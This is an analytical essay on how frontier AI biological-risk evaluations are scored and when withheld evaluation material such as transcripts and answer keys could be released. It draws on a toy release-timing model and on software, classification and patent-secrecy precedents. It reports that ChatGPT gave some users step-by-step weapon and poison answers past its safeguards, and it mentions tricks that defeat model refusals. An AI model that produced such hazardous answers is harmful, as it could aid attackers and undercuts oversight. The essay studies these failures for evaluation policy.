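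Using several tests reduces the damage from any one badly set threshold. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the thresholds for "High" capability on three of four evaluations after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI kept the High rating. One bad threshold would probably not have changed that rating, but four thresholds based on the same mistaken idea about attackers could have.

An outside evaluator that depends on developers for access could have a weaker form of the developers' incentive to under-report risk, and any resulting bias may affect all of its work. SecureBio says that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities but that it kept control of the methods itself. SecureBio also reviews its assessments against AEF-1, a published standard for independent evaluators. Readers still need a way to tell whether such precautions work.

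Reviewers can rarely tell from one assessment whether an assessor is biased, because unbiased assessors also make mistakes. If an unbiased assessor is equally likely to err in either direction, two errors will both understate risk one time in four, while eight errors will all understate it one time in 256. Finding eight errors could take years of assessments. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to find both kinds of error, which may not be true if parts of the record are withheld. If the published parts mostly reveal one kind, reviewers could mistake an unbiased assessor for a biased one, or the reverse.

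### Two findings that came late

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Active Site trial mentioned earlier, which tested whether AI helped novices with real laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks that together stood in for part of a virology project. The laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026.

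In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. These percentages represent roughly four people and five people, far too few to show whether AI helped. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

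The paper's results were already about old models when it appeared. OpenAI had released GPT-5 during the trial's last month. Two months after publication, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and found it was the first OpenAI model to outscore every human expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. By then, the trial's results were of little use for deciding what safeguards the newest models needed.

The Active Site trial could still inform the longer-lasting question of how well a high benchmark score predicts practical help. It suggests that models which do well on written biology questions may give novices only modest help in the lab. Evaluators will need to know this when they assess the next model too, although better models may narrow the gap between scores and practical help. Ho and Berg proposed in June 2025 that developers run such in-depth studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months.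 The Active Site trial took about eight months from its first sessions to publication. At that pace, each study would be published after the next one had begun.

The other late case is GPT-5 itself. In August 2025 OpenAI said it would treat the model's reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry. It called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, employees had kept finding problematic responses after the model's release.

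Hundreds of ChatGPT users reportedly asked about biological weapons and poisons from the summer of 2025 onward. OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests, according to Business Today, but some users received step-by-step answers that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. This doesn't show that anyone could have used the answers to make a weapon. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the incidents to the authorities, which the law did not require. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

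Neither outlet gives OpenAI's reason for lowering the rating, and The Decoder does not say whether the change affected the public classification or only an internal one. Further testing may have shown that the original precaution was excessive, in which case lowering the rating was right. But without knowing the reason, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was correcting the rating or giving in to commercial pressure.

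According to the newspaper, people inside OpenAI had the relevant evidence months before the public heard about it, so the delays came after the problem was found. The first was between the employees who found the responses and the people who set the rating, and the second was between OpenAI and everyone else. Hazardous content does not explain the second delay, because OpenAI could have announced a changed rating and a general reason for it without publishing any dangerous answers. By July 2026 several newer models had superseded GPT-5, and the report came too late to affect the decisions OpenAI had made about that model the previous autumn.

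### What later evidence can check

Scoring means checking an evaluation's claims against later evidence or expert re-examination. An evaluator can learn almost nothing about the accuracy of a low-risk judgement by waiting to see whether anyone carries out an attack.

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1.1 in 1,000 if the low-risk judgement is right and 5 in 1,000 if it is wrong. The chance of a year without an attack is then 99.89% in the first case and 99.5% in the second. Someone who started out thinking the two cases equally likely would be 50.1% confident in the low-risk judgement after one quiet year and about 51% confident after ten, by which time nobody would care about the model.

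A high-risk judgement is no easier to check against later events, because the safeguards it led to may have prevented an attack. If an attack did occur, investigators would still have to find out whether the attacker used the model and whether it helped. Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and OpenAI similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

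Evaluators can instead check the smaller claims behind the judgement. They can repeat a test to see whether they get the same score, ask new experts to re-mark the answer key, or compare refusal rates measured before release with the answers users receive afterwards. According to the newspaper, ChatGPT gave users step-by-step answers. This is evidence against any claim that the safeguards reliably blocked such requests, but much weaker evidence about whether GPT-5 could have enabled an attack.

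OpenAI gives credit for refusals because it suspects that they hide some of what a model knows, and GPT-Rosalind-6 allows an unusually clean check of that suspicion. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of questions and scored 63.3% without that credit. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, with the same weights and no extra training, refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. The higher score is what one would expect if refusals had been hiding knowledge, so it supports OpenAI's decision to adjust for them. A reader who took Astra's unadjusted score as the limit of its knowledge could have been wrong by 15 percentage points. The higher score doesn't show whether that knowledge would help anyone in a laboratory.

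Checks like these get harder over time. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those it published at launch. It also says that scores from earlier reports may not be directly comparable because its graders and datasets can change. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra in under three weeks, and one of them behaved very differently from the released version. To check an old result, a reviewer needs to know exactly which version produced it and have some way to run that version again. If the developer has kept neither the model nor its transcripts, the reviewer may have only the published number.

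### What scoring is worth when it comes late

Late scoring can still improve the next test. The wrong advice in the Active Site transcripts was found too late for that trial, but a future trial can record such advice from the start and measure how much it matters. This benefit depends on the methods staying in use. Finding a flaw in the wording of one retired question helps little, but a flaw in how evaluators count refusals could affect future tests.

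An evaluation can also give an assessor a track record that could help governments and customers decide how far to trust its next report, but only if the assessor makes claims that could turn out wrong. OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence about GPT-5 is hard to score because "definitive" is vague. A prediction that the model would less than double novices' success on a specified task would be much easier to score. However, the Active Site interval includes values on both sides of a doubling, so the trial could not have shown whether such a prediction about the mid-2025 models was right. A useful track record therefore needs larger trials as well as clearer claims.

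The remaining benefit is accountability. If evaluators and developers expect someone to examine their work eventually, they have a reason to be careful and to write down why they changed their minds. It is uncertain how strong that reason is, since the people responsible may have left by then and there may be no penalty for having been wrong. A record of who knew what and when would help. In the GPT-5 case, a dated note of the evidence behind the lower rating would let a reviewer judge whether the decision was reasonable given what OpenAI knew in autumn 2025. A reviewer could still use that note in 2030, long after people had stopped using the model.

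## A model for weighing hazard against relevance over time

A simple model can put the value of outside checking and the hazard of releasing withheld content on one scale and calculate the best release date. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, so its dates are not recommendations. It shows how the best date moves when hazard and relevance change at different speeds.

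### The net value of release

Let t be the number of months since the developer published the model report. The value of one month of public error-checking is v(t). The expected harm in a month from the content being public is h(t), the chance that the release leads to an attack in that month multiplied by the damage. Only marginal hazard counts towards h. Both v and h are measured in points, an arbitrary unit. The discount rate r sets how much less a distant gain or loss counts than a present one.

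If the evaluator releases the content in month T, the net value is

N(T) = ∫ [v(t) − h(t)] · e^(−rt) dt, from t = T to infinity.

The integral has no end date because nobody can take the content back. An evaluator who never releases it gets 0.

Waiting one more month avoids that month's harm, h, but gives up the value of that month's checking, v, so waiting is worthwhile while h is greater than v. But this rule only compares one month with the next, so it can mislead someone choosing between release and permanent secrecy.

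### Lasting hazard favours release now or never

Suppose that checking is worth 10 points a month at first and that this value halves every 6 months. The hazard stays at 0.5 points a month, and the discount rate r is 0.01 a month, so harm ten years away counts for about 30% as much as the same harm today. In total, future checking is then worth about 80 points and future harm comes to 50, so immediate release gains about 30 points.

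Release after a 12-month embargo loses about 27 points. Checking is still worth 2.5 points in that month, five times the harm, but its value drops below the harm at about 26 months, and the harm continues indefinitely. The evaluator has missed the most useful year of checking and still takes on almost all of the harm. Even a four-month delay eliminates the whole gain.

If the hazard is 1 point a month, immediate release loses about 20 points and permanent withholding is best. In both versions, an intermediate embargo is worse than either extreme. For any constant hazard h and steadily falling relevance, immediate release is best if h is below r/(r + d) times the starting value of checking, where d is the rate at which relevance decays. Otherwise, it is best never to release. With these numbers, the threshold is about 8% of the starting value, or 0.8 points a month.

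That limit depends heavily on the discount rate. Halving r to 0.005 doubles the lasting harm to 100 points, which turns immediate release from a gain of 30 into a loss of 17. With no discounting, the total harm from a permanent hazard grows without bound, so release always produces a loss. Anyone who recommends release on these grounds should say how they value harm in later decades.

### Falling hazard can give a best date

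An embargo makes more sense when the hazard starts out greater than the value of checking but falls faster. Answers to general-knowledge questions might fit this pattern if evaluators keep using the test for years while open-weight models become able to produce the same answers.

Let hazard start at h0 and decay at rate g, and let relevance start at v0 and decay at the slower rate d. The two are equal, and release is best, at

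T* = ln(h0/v0) / (g − d).

If the hazard starts at four times the value of checking, and hazard halves every 6 months while relevance halves every 18, then T* is 18 months. By then hazard has halved three times and relevance once, and the two extra halvings cancel the initial fourfold difference.

The discount rate does not affect the best release date, T*, because it reduces both sides equally. The results depend heavily on the decay rates. If relevance halves every 9 months, T* doubles to 36 months and the gain from releasing on that date shrinks from about 53 points to less than 2. An evaluator who isn't sure that hazard is falling faster than relevance has little reason to trust the formula.

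The formula also assumes that checking starts to pay on the day of release, but outsiders need time to find an error and persuade the developer to accept it. Suppose this takes 6 months, while an attacker can use the content immediately. The best date becomes

T* = [ln(h0/v0) + (d + r) · 6] / (g − d),

which is about 22 months, and the gain falls to about 33 points.

| Length of embargo | Lasting hazard, h = 0.5 | Lasting hazard, h = 1 | Falling hazard | Falling hazard, 6-month review lag |
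|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | −20 | −113 | −165 |
| 6 months | −10 | −57 | +4 | −35 |
| 12 months | −27 | −71 | +45 | +15 |
| 18 months | −33 | −75 | +53 | +31 |
| 24 months | −35 | −75 | +49 | +32 |
| 36 months | −34 | −69 | +32 | +23 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who ignores the lag and releases at 18 months loses only about 2 points compared with the new best date. The lag itself causes a loss of about 20 points. Handling corrections faster would therefore help much more than setting the embargo date more precisely. The lag also reverses the advice for a lasting hazard of 0.5 points, where immediate release changes from a gain of 30 points to a loss of about 12.

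When the hazard falls over time, releasing too early loses more points than releasing too late. Without the lag, releasing a year before the best date loses about 49 points, compared with about 12 for releasing a year after it. This is a reason to err towards a later date for content that becomes safer, but a late release has no benefit if the hazard is lasting.

### One date for a whole record

The hazard of an evaluation record's parts changes differently over time, so no single embargo date is best for the whole report. The next table adds up three parts. The settings have no hazard, and their relevance starts at 10 points and halves every 6 months. The general-knowledge answers follow the falling-hazard example without a lag, and the marking rubric has a lasting hazard of 1 point a month.

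| Part | Release now | Release at 18 months | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test settings | +80 | +8 | 0 |
| General-knowledge answers | −113 | +53 | 0 |
| Detailed marking rubric | −20 | −75 | 0 |
| Whole record together | −53 | −14 | 0 |

Releasing the whole record on a single date never gives a gain, so an evaluator who has to choose one date will withhold everything. If the evaluator instead releases the settings now, releases the answers at 18 months and withholds the rubric, the total is about +132. The settings provide more than half of that total and involve no trade-off.

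Simply adding the parts together overstates how separable they are. A transcript is harder to check without the rubric the graders used, so the value of one part can depend on whether another is public. Splitting a record also takes staff time, but neither problem is a good reason to delay publishing the settings.

### Harm that nobody can estimate

The model needs a value for h, but the chance that one release causes a catastrophe is too small to measure. In the invented example used earlier, publishing a protocol adds 0.1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. If a point is worth $10,000, the first month of checking is worth $100,000. If the hazard is also lasting, release is the worse choice whenever the expected damage from an attack exceeds about $1 billion, and a serious pandemic could cost far more.

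But public checking may also help prevent a catastrophe, by revealing that a widely used model is more dangerous than its developer thinks. If checking prevents the same kind of attack that publication makes more likely, the size of the damage cancels out of the comparison. Release is then the better choice if checking initially lowers the monthly chance of an attack by at least 12 or 13 times as much as publication raises it. An expert panel could at least debate that ratio without first estimating the cost of a pandemic.

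A small chance that h is high can decide whether to release. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that a lasting hazard is 0.1 points a month but sees a 5% chance that it is 10. Immediate release still gains about 20 points on average. If the chance of the higher hazard is 10%, release loses about 29 points on average. The decision therefore depends on whether that chance is 5% or 10%, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish the two. In such cases, giving a range of answers is more honest than giving one best date.

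### Irreversible release and the value of waiting

Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, mostly for land and investment. The standard source is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later restates the problem using two periods. A decision-maker can develop a piece of land now or wait. Development is permanent and its future benefits are uncertain, but the decision-maker will know them by the start of the second period.

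Someone who waits can learn which use of the land is better before choosing. Conventional cost-benefit analysis instead picks the use that looks better on average today. The expected value of choosing after learning is never lower than that of choosing before, and the difference is the option value. Fisher stresses that postponement has this value only because the decision-maker learns from it. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value*, which uses the older name for the same idea, likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

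Releasing hazardous content resembles developing the land. Suppose that a lasting hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1 point a month. The average is 0.5, so immediate release gains about 30 points, as before. If specialists can establish the value within one month, the evaluator should wait and release only if the hazard is 0, which gains about 35 points on average. If they need three months, the average gain is 27 points, less than immediate release gains. The two options break even at about ten weeks.

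A short wait can be right even when the hazard is lasting, provided someone uses the time to examine the content. If nobody reviews the record during the embargo, the findings go unchecked and the evaluator learns nothing from the delay.

Option value alone may not decide many cases. An OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary problems of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. By analogy, evaluators would put most of their effort into estimating v and h. However, this is only one study of forests, and the chapter reports too little evidence to say whether its result is general.

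Economists also disagree about how far the theory extends. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) write in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount invested. Later economists argued that the result often fails when people can choose how much to commit. Narain and colleagues reply that it holds widely, and that the two real exceptions they examine are probably unimportant in practice. The all-or-nothing result is enough for deciding whether to release one answer key. How much detail to put in a summary is a matter of degree, so the theory supports caution there less firmly.

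Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. OECD uses the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds, in a similar model, that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and dangerous tipping points may come soon. An undiscovered error that understates an AI model's danger is a similar reason not to wait. If the AI model is already in wide use and the specialists will take a year, an attack that checking might have prevented could happen in that time, and it would be as irreversible as the release.

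### Different winners and losers

N(T) adds everyone's gains and losses together, although they fall on different people. Researchers and customers get much of the benefit of a corrected evaluation, while an attack could kill people in countries that had no say in the release, and a positive total doesn't make that fair. Some people would give the harm extra weight because the victims did not consent, which in the model means multiplying h by more than 1. With a lasting hazard of 0.5 points, a multiplier of 1.6 is enough to reverse the advice to release.

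The developer's calculation may differ from the public's. Suppose the developer receives a tenth of the benefit of checking and expects to bear a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. It would then lose about 2 points by releasing content that gains the public 30. Embarrassment over a mistake would widen the gap.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies' product releases as options of this kind. The model has quiet spells while a company waits, bursts of reversible patches, and rarer changes that are harder to undo. In this model, silence is the company's best strategy, but users may still need the information.

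People also have a reason to delay disclosing evidence that reflects badly on them. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), a theoretical paper on when people reveal evidence, examines cases in which an impatient sender discloses good evidence at once. Disclosing bad evidence lowers the audience's confidence in the sender right away, but it also ends the suspicion that silence creates, so the sender may reveal it later. A developer with full control over an embargo would have a similar incentive to use it to delay unwelcome results.

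### When the finding itself changes the hazard

The model treats v and h as separate, but both can depend on what the evaluation found. If an AI system answered dangerous questions correctly and completely, its transcripts are more hazardous than those of a system that failed. They may also most need outside checking, because a mistaken low-risk rating would matter most for such a system.

Averaging across records can hide one that is too hazardous to release. Suppose nine records in ten start with 6 points a month of checking value and have a lasting hazard of 0.1, while the tenth starts with 46 points and has a lasting hazard of 4.1. The averages are 10 and 0.5, as before. Releasing any of the nine gains about 38 points, but releasing the tenth loses about 43. An evaluator who releases all ten because the average gain is positive makes a serious mistake with the tenth.

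Withholding only the tenth record causes a different problem, because readers will notice the gap and infer that the model did well on something dangerous. The evaluator can mostly avoid this by deciding before the test which kinds of content it will withhold regardless of the result. It will then also withhold some harmless transcripts, which is a reason to keep the category narrow.

### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

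Software security has the best-developed economic models of disclosure timing. When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, a coordinator can give the vendor a protected period to write a patch before the flaw becomes public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the length of that period as a policy choice that affects the speed and quality of the vendor's patch. According to the summary of this result in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write the patch but short enough to make it hurry. The industry usually allows 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

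The illustration above assumes that the evaluator's announcements don't affect hazard or relevance, but a deadline that spurs someone to act can change the hazard path. If the threat of publication cuts the half-life of the falling hazard from 6 months to 4, the best embargo falls from 18 months to about 10 and the gain rises from 53 points to about 92. This could apply to a trick for getting dangerous answers out of a model that the developer hosts, because the developer can block the trick, but not to a laboratory protocol, which no vendor can patch.

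Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against carrying conclusions over from software to other fields. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the patch out automatically, but some biological viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against. They add that publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves.

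How hard a flaw is to find also matters in the software models. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when a hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. A hacker who would have found the flaw anyway gains little from the announcement. This result gives little support for publishing a troubleshooting answer, because a novice who would never have worked it out gains much more.

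Shevlane and Dafoe also challenge an assumption behind the T* formula. They think researchers should not justify a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. An evaluator might forecast a falling hazard because it expects rivals to release similar answer keys. If the rivals reason the same way, each will use the others' expected releases to justify its own, and the hazard of any one release will fall only because attackers can already get the information elsewhere. It is safer to count equivalent publications only once they appear, and to recalculate T* as evidence arrives.

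Even in software, the conditions that made a protected period work are weakening. Landolt and colleagues list three: attackers do not already know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before others rediscover it, and attackers need longer to turn a patch into an attack than users need to install it. AI agents now make all three harder to meet. According to data in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the median time from disclosure of a flaw to its first trusted exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 0 days in 2025–2026. The dates come from mixed sources and do not prove that AI caused the fall, but they suggest that a review lag has become riskier in software, because attackers start sooner while defenders still need time.

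Landolt and colleagues propose giving defenders a new AI model before the public gets it. In their game, simultaneous release equips attackers and defenders equally, and an embargo leaves both with the older model. Defenders gain a lead only if they get access early. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. The game covers only cyberattacks, and its estimates of what each side can do come from a panel of language models, which is a weak basis for exact dates.

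In N(T), content is either secret or public, which leaves out early access for approved reviewers. If those reviewers could do half of the useful checking in confidence and without leaks, public release would contribute only the other half. The best embargo in the falling-hazard example would then lengthen from 18 months to 27, and a lasting hazard of 0.5 points would be enough to justify never releasing the content.

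## Fixed embargo periods

A fixed embargo ends on a date the holder sets in advance, regardless of what has happened to the model or the hazard by then. The closest thing to a proposed period for AI-bio evaluations comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which suggests that evaluators may share details of a specific model vulnerability more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a preset time, "e.g., 12 months". A vulnerability here means a way of getting hazardous output from one particular model. The suggestion does not cover answer keys, marking rubrics or full threat models. The Forum puts private test datasets in its most restricted tier, along with vulnerabilities, but gives no period for them.

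Even for vulnerabilities, the Forum does not explain why it chose 12 months, when that period begins, or whether "more widely" means to the public or only to a larger circle of experts. Elsewhere in the document, it advises against publishing findings about an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. If the developer never fixes it, one passage allows wider sharing after a year and the other rules out publication permanently. The two passages are consistent only if the wider sharing excludes the public.

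### The parts of a fixed period

A workable embargo rule must specify when the period starts, how long it lasts (12 months, for example), what happens by default when it ends, who can extend it, what is exempt, and who has to justify further secrecy.

An embargo's start date can matter as much as its length. The Active Site paper came out six months after the trial's laboratory work ended. A 12-month embargo on the transcripts would have ended in August 2026 if it ran from the end of the laboratory work, and in February 2027 if it ran from the paper's publication. Counting from publication also lets researchers extend an embargo by publishing late. The model's release is a safer starting point because outsiders can see when it happens, and a developer is unlikely to postpone a launch to keep a transcript private.

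Whoever wants to depart from the default has to make the argument. When the default is to release the content, the person who wants secrecy must explain why, but when the default is secrecy, an outsider has to argue for releasing something they have never read.

Three systems answer all or most of these questions. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, sets out its answers in a policy that it last updated in July 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs classified records in the United States. American officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, under terms that PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms* summarises.

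| Part | Software flaws | US classified records | US patent secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Report to the software's vendor | Classification decision or creation of the record | Date of the secrecy order |
| Length | 90 days | Up to 25 years in most cases, and 10 if the official cannot choose a date | One year |
| Default at the end | Publication | Declassification | The order lapses |
| Extension | 14 days, if a fix is on its way | To 50 or 75 years | One year at a time |
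| Special cases | 7 days for flaws that attackers already use | Nine categories, including weapons of mass destruction | None in the summary |
| Who must justify more secrecy | The vendor, by committing to a fix | The agency that wants it | The agency that objects to disclosure |

### Ninety days for a software flaw

When Project Zero sends a vendor a technical report on a flaw, the vendor has a fixed period to fix it. If the vendor ships a fix in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install it, then publishes the details. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero normally publishes them that day. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes without waiting.

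The team had previously let vendors choose the timing for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Between February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension, and July 2025, it tracked 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 more during the extra 14 days. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3%, with no patch available. It made larger exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest, for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, lasted 216 days.

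Of the 298 flaws still open 90 days after Project Zero reported them, vendors fixed 238 within the next two weeks. This looks like the effect of a deadline, but Project Zero grants the extra two weeks only to vendors who have promised a fix, so some of those patches would have arrived then anyway. One vendor also responded 40% faster over seven years. These figures are Project Zero's own and have no comparison group. The team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those from researchers who set no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from slower fixes for the flaws those researchers reported.

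Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm because a typical report describes only one of the flaws an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could usually have found another flaw. Neither reason applies to the answers to a laboratory troubleshooting test, which help novices most. The reasoning applies better to a trick that defeats the safeguards of a model on the developer's own servers. OpenAI needed only seven days to supply new configurations after SecureBio reported the drop in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. A ninety-day embargo would have given more than enough time for that weakness, although harder ones could take much longer.

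In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero also publishes the vendor, product, reporting date and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds all technical details (Willis, 2025). Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* was still listing new cases on 3 November 2026, including flaws in Apple software with deadlines of 28 January 2027.

An AI evaluator could keep a similar public list of what it withholds and until when. The wording would have to differ, because Willis relies on nobody being surprised to hear of another software flaw, whereas announcing that a named model has an unrepaired weakness in biology would show attackers where to look. An entry such as "answer key, protocol test, withheld until 1 March" would not help attackers, and outsiders could still notice if 1 March passed without a release.

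### Twenty-five years for a state secret

An American official who classifies a record must also set a date or event for its declassification, based on how long the information is likely to stay sensitive. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of their 25th year, "whether or not the records have been reviewed".

An agency can apply to exempt records from automatic declassification. One of the nine exemption categories covers information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. The agency must apply at least a year before the records are due to be declassified, describe the information, explain the danger and propose a new declassification date. If a panel drawn from several agencies does not approve the exemption, the records are declassified, according to the National Archives' *Exemptions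 from Automatic Declassification*.

Exempt records go through the same process again at 50 years, but agencies can keep "key design concepts" of weapons of mass destruction classified past that point without the panel's approval. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, confirmed this in a notice to agencies (ISOO (2025)). The regulation reproduced by FindLaw involves the panel again at 75 years, so the most dangerous material can go for decades without an outside check. Evaluators would do better to require more independent review as the embargo gets longer.

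These rules are still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) sets out the same 10-year and 25-year limits. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) also treats the 2009 order as current classification law. Neither mentions any amendment to the order.

The order reserves most 50-year exemptions for "extraordinary cases", but the Federation of American Scientists' *New Exemptions from 50 Year Declassification Approved* found that dozens of agencies had one, including every major national security agency. Even the United States Mint had permission to keep some 75-year-old information secret. John Fitzpatrick, then the director of the oversight office, replied that the panel had approved no blanket exemptions and had made several agencies narrow their requests. The Mint's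 exemption covered only the security specifications of the Fort Knox gold depository.

The latest list, from ISOO (2026), gives some support to both sides. Of the 32 bodies on it, 28 hold at least one 50-year exemption. But the number that can use the general exemption for weapons of mass destruction falls from 20 at 25 years to nine at 50 and two at 75. Nineteen can use another 50-year exemption, for key design concepts. The list counts bodies rather than documents, so it does not show how much information stays secret.

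Outsiders can also request a particular record before its date arrives, but this works much less well. The appeals panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them there because an agency had missed its deadline to reply. With an automatic date, the public at least does not have to depend on an official answering a request.

### The 2002 withdrawals

Old weapons research became a public worry after the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected at least 18 people and killed five. In January 2002 the New York Times reported that the government was selling hundreds of declassified documents that amounted to "cookbooks" for biological weapons. According to the Associated Press' *Germ documents debated* (2002), a retired Army colonel, Harry Dangerfield, was preparing a report that would call for reclassifying more than 200 of them. A 1995 presidential order barred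 such reclassification.

Secrecy News' *Do Declassified Bioweapon Documents Pose a Threat?* (2002) questioned the alarm, calling the cookbook comparison misleading and warning against a hasty response. The disagreement over horsepox was much the same, about how much a written account enables its reader to do.

By February 2002, the government had withdrawn more than 6,600 technical reports on biological and chemical weapons production from public access, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2002), citing the Times. The White House chief of staff then extended the review to every agency, telling them in *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Card, 2002) to protect such information "regardless of its age". The attached guidance instructed agencies to reclassify papers they had declassified but never released to the public.

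In an article carried by Police1, Raymond Zilinskas, who had co-written a report on bioterrorism, said of the copies people had already bought, "We can't get it back." He hoped only to stop further copies from spreading.

Officials can still consider records sensitive after a long embargo would have expired. Aftergood (2006), in *Engineering Bio-Terror Agents*, described a researcher who asked the National Archives for files from 1946 to 1956 on Fort Detrick, the home of the Army's former germ-weapons programme. Staff brought her 16 cartons in which every file had been replaced by a withdrawal slip dated after 2002. The papers were between 46 and 56 years old in 2002, so even a 50-year embargo would have released some of them before officials withdrew them.

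The withdrawals show that officials had lost confidence in earlier decisions, but not that anybody had misused the reports, and a government that has just suffered an attack may overestimate the danger. Fixed dates still have a weakness, since officials who chose one in the 1970s could not have known how dangerous the reports would seem after the anthrax letters. Under the 2009 order, an agency may reclassify released information only if it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. An evaluator could almost never meet that condition for an answer key posted online.

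Archivists also removed some records in secret. In 2002 the National Archives agreed to reseal previously public CIA and Pentagon records and to keep quiet about intelligence agencies' role, according to the Associated Press' *National Archives Agreed to Documents Coverup* (2006). A public list of withheld items would have made the resealing much harder to hide.

### Patent secrecy, one year at a time

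A patent secrecy order lasts a year unless an agency renews it. This means nobody has to predict the hazard decades ahead, but in practice agencies renew nearly all of the orders.

The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported 5,784 invention secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2017. Officials had imposed 132 new orders that year and rescinded 28. Later figures in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* follow the same pattern.

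| Fiscal year | In force at the start | New | Rescinded | In force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,915 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 5,976 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 6,057 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 6,155 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

In every row, the opening number plus the new orders minus the rescinded ones equals the closing number, so no orders lapsed without being counted as rescinded. At least 99% of existing orders therefore continued each year, and in 2021 all of them did.

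Some of these inventions may well be as sensitive now as when the inventor applied. The totals don't distinguish careful renewals from routine ones, and they cover all kinds of military technology rather than biology specifically. But a yearly review that ends in renewal more than 99% of the time is a poor safeguard against needless secrecy. The agency that wanted the secrecy has no obvious reason to change its mind, and renewing is safer for an official than being responsible for a release that goes wrong. An AI developer that reviewed its own embargoes every year would have the same incentives to renew them, as well as a commercial one.

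### Laws that require storage but set no release date

Two American states now require AI developers to keep what they cut from published safety documents. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may redact these documents as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law sets no date for publishing the redacted material and does not specify when the five years begin.

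New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duties to explain redactions and keep the originals for five years, according to the law firm Davis Polk and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster adds that the two states require identical transparency reports. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

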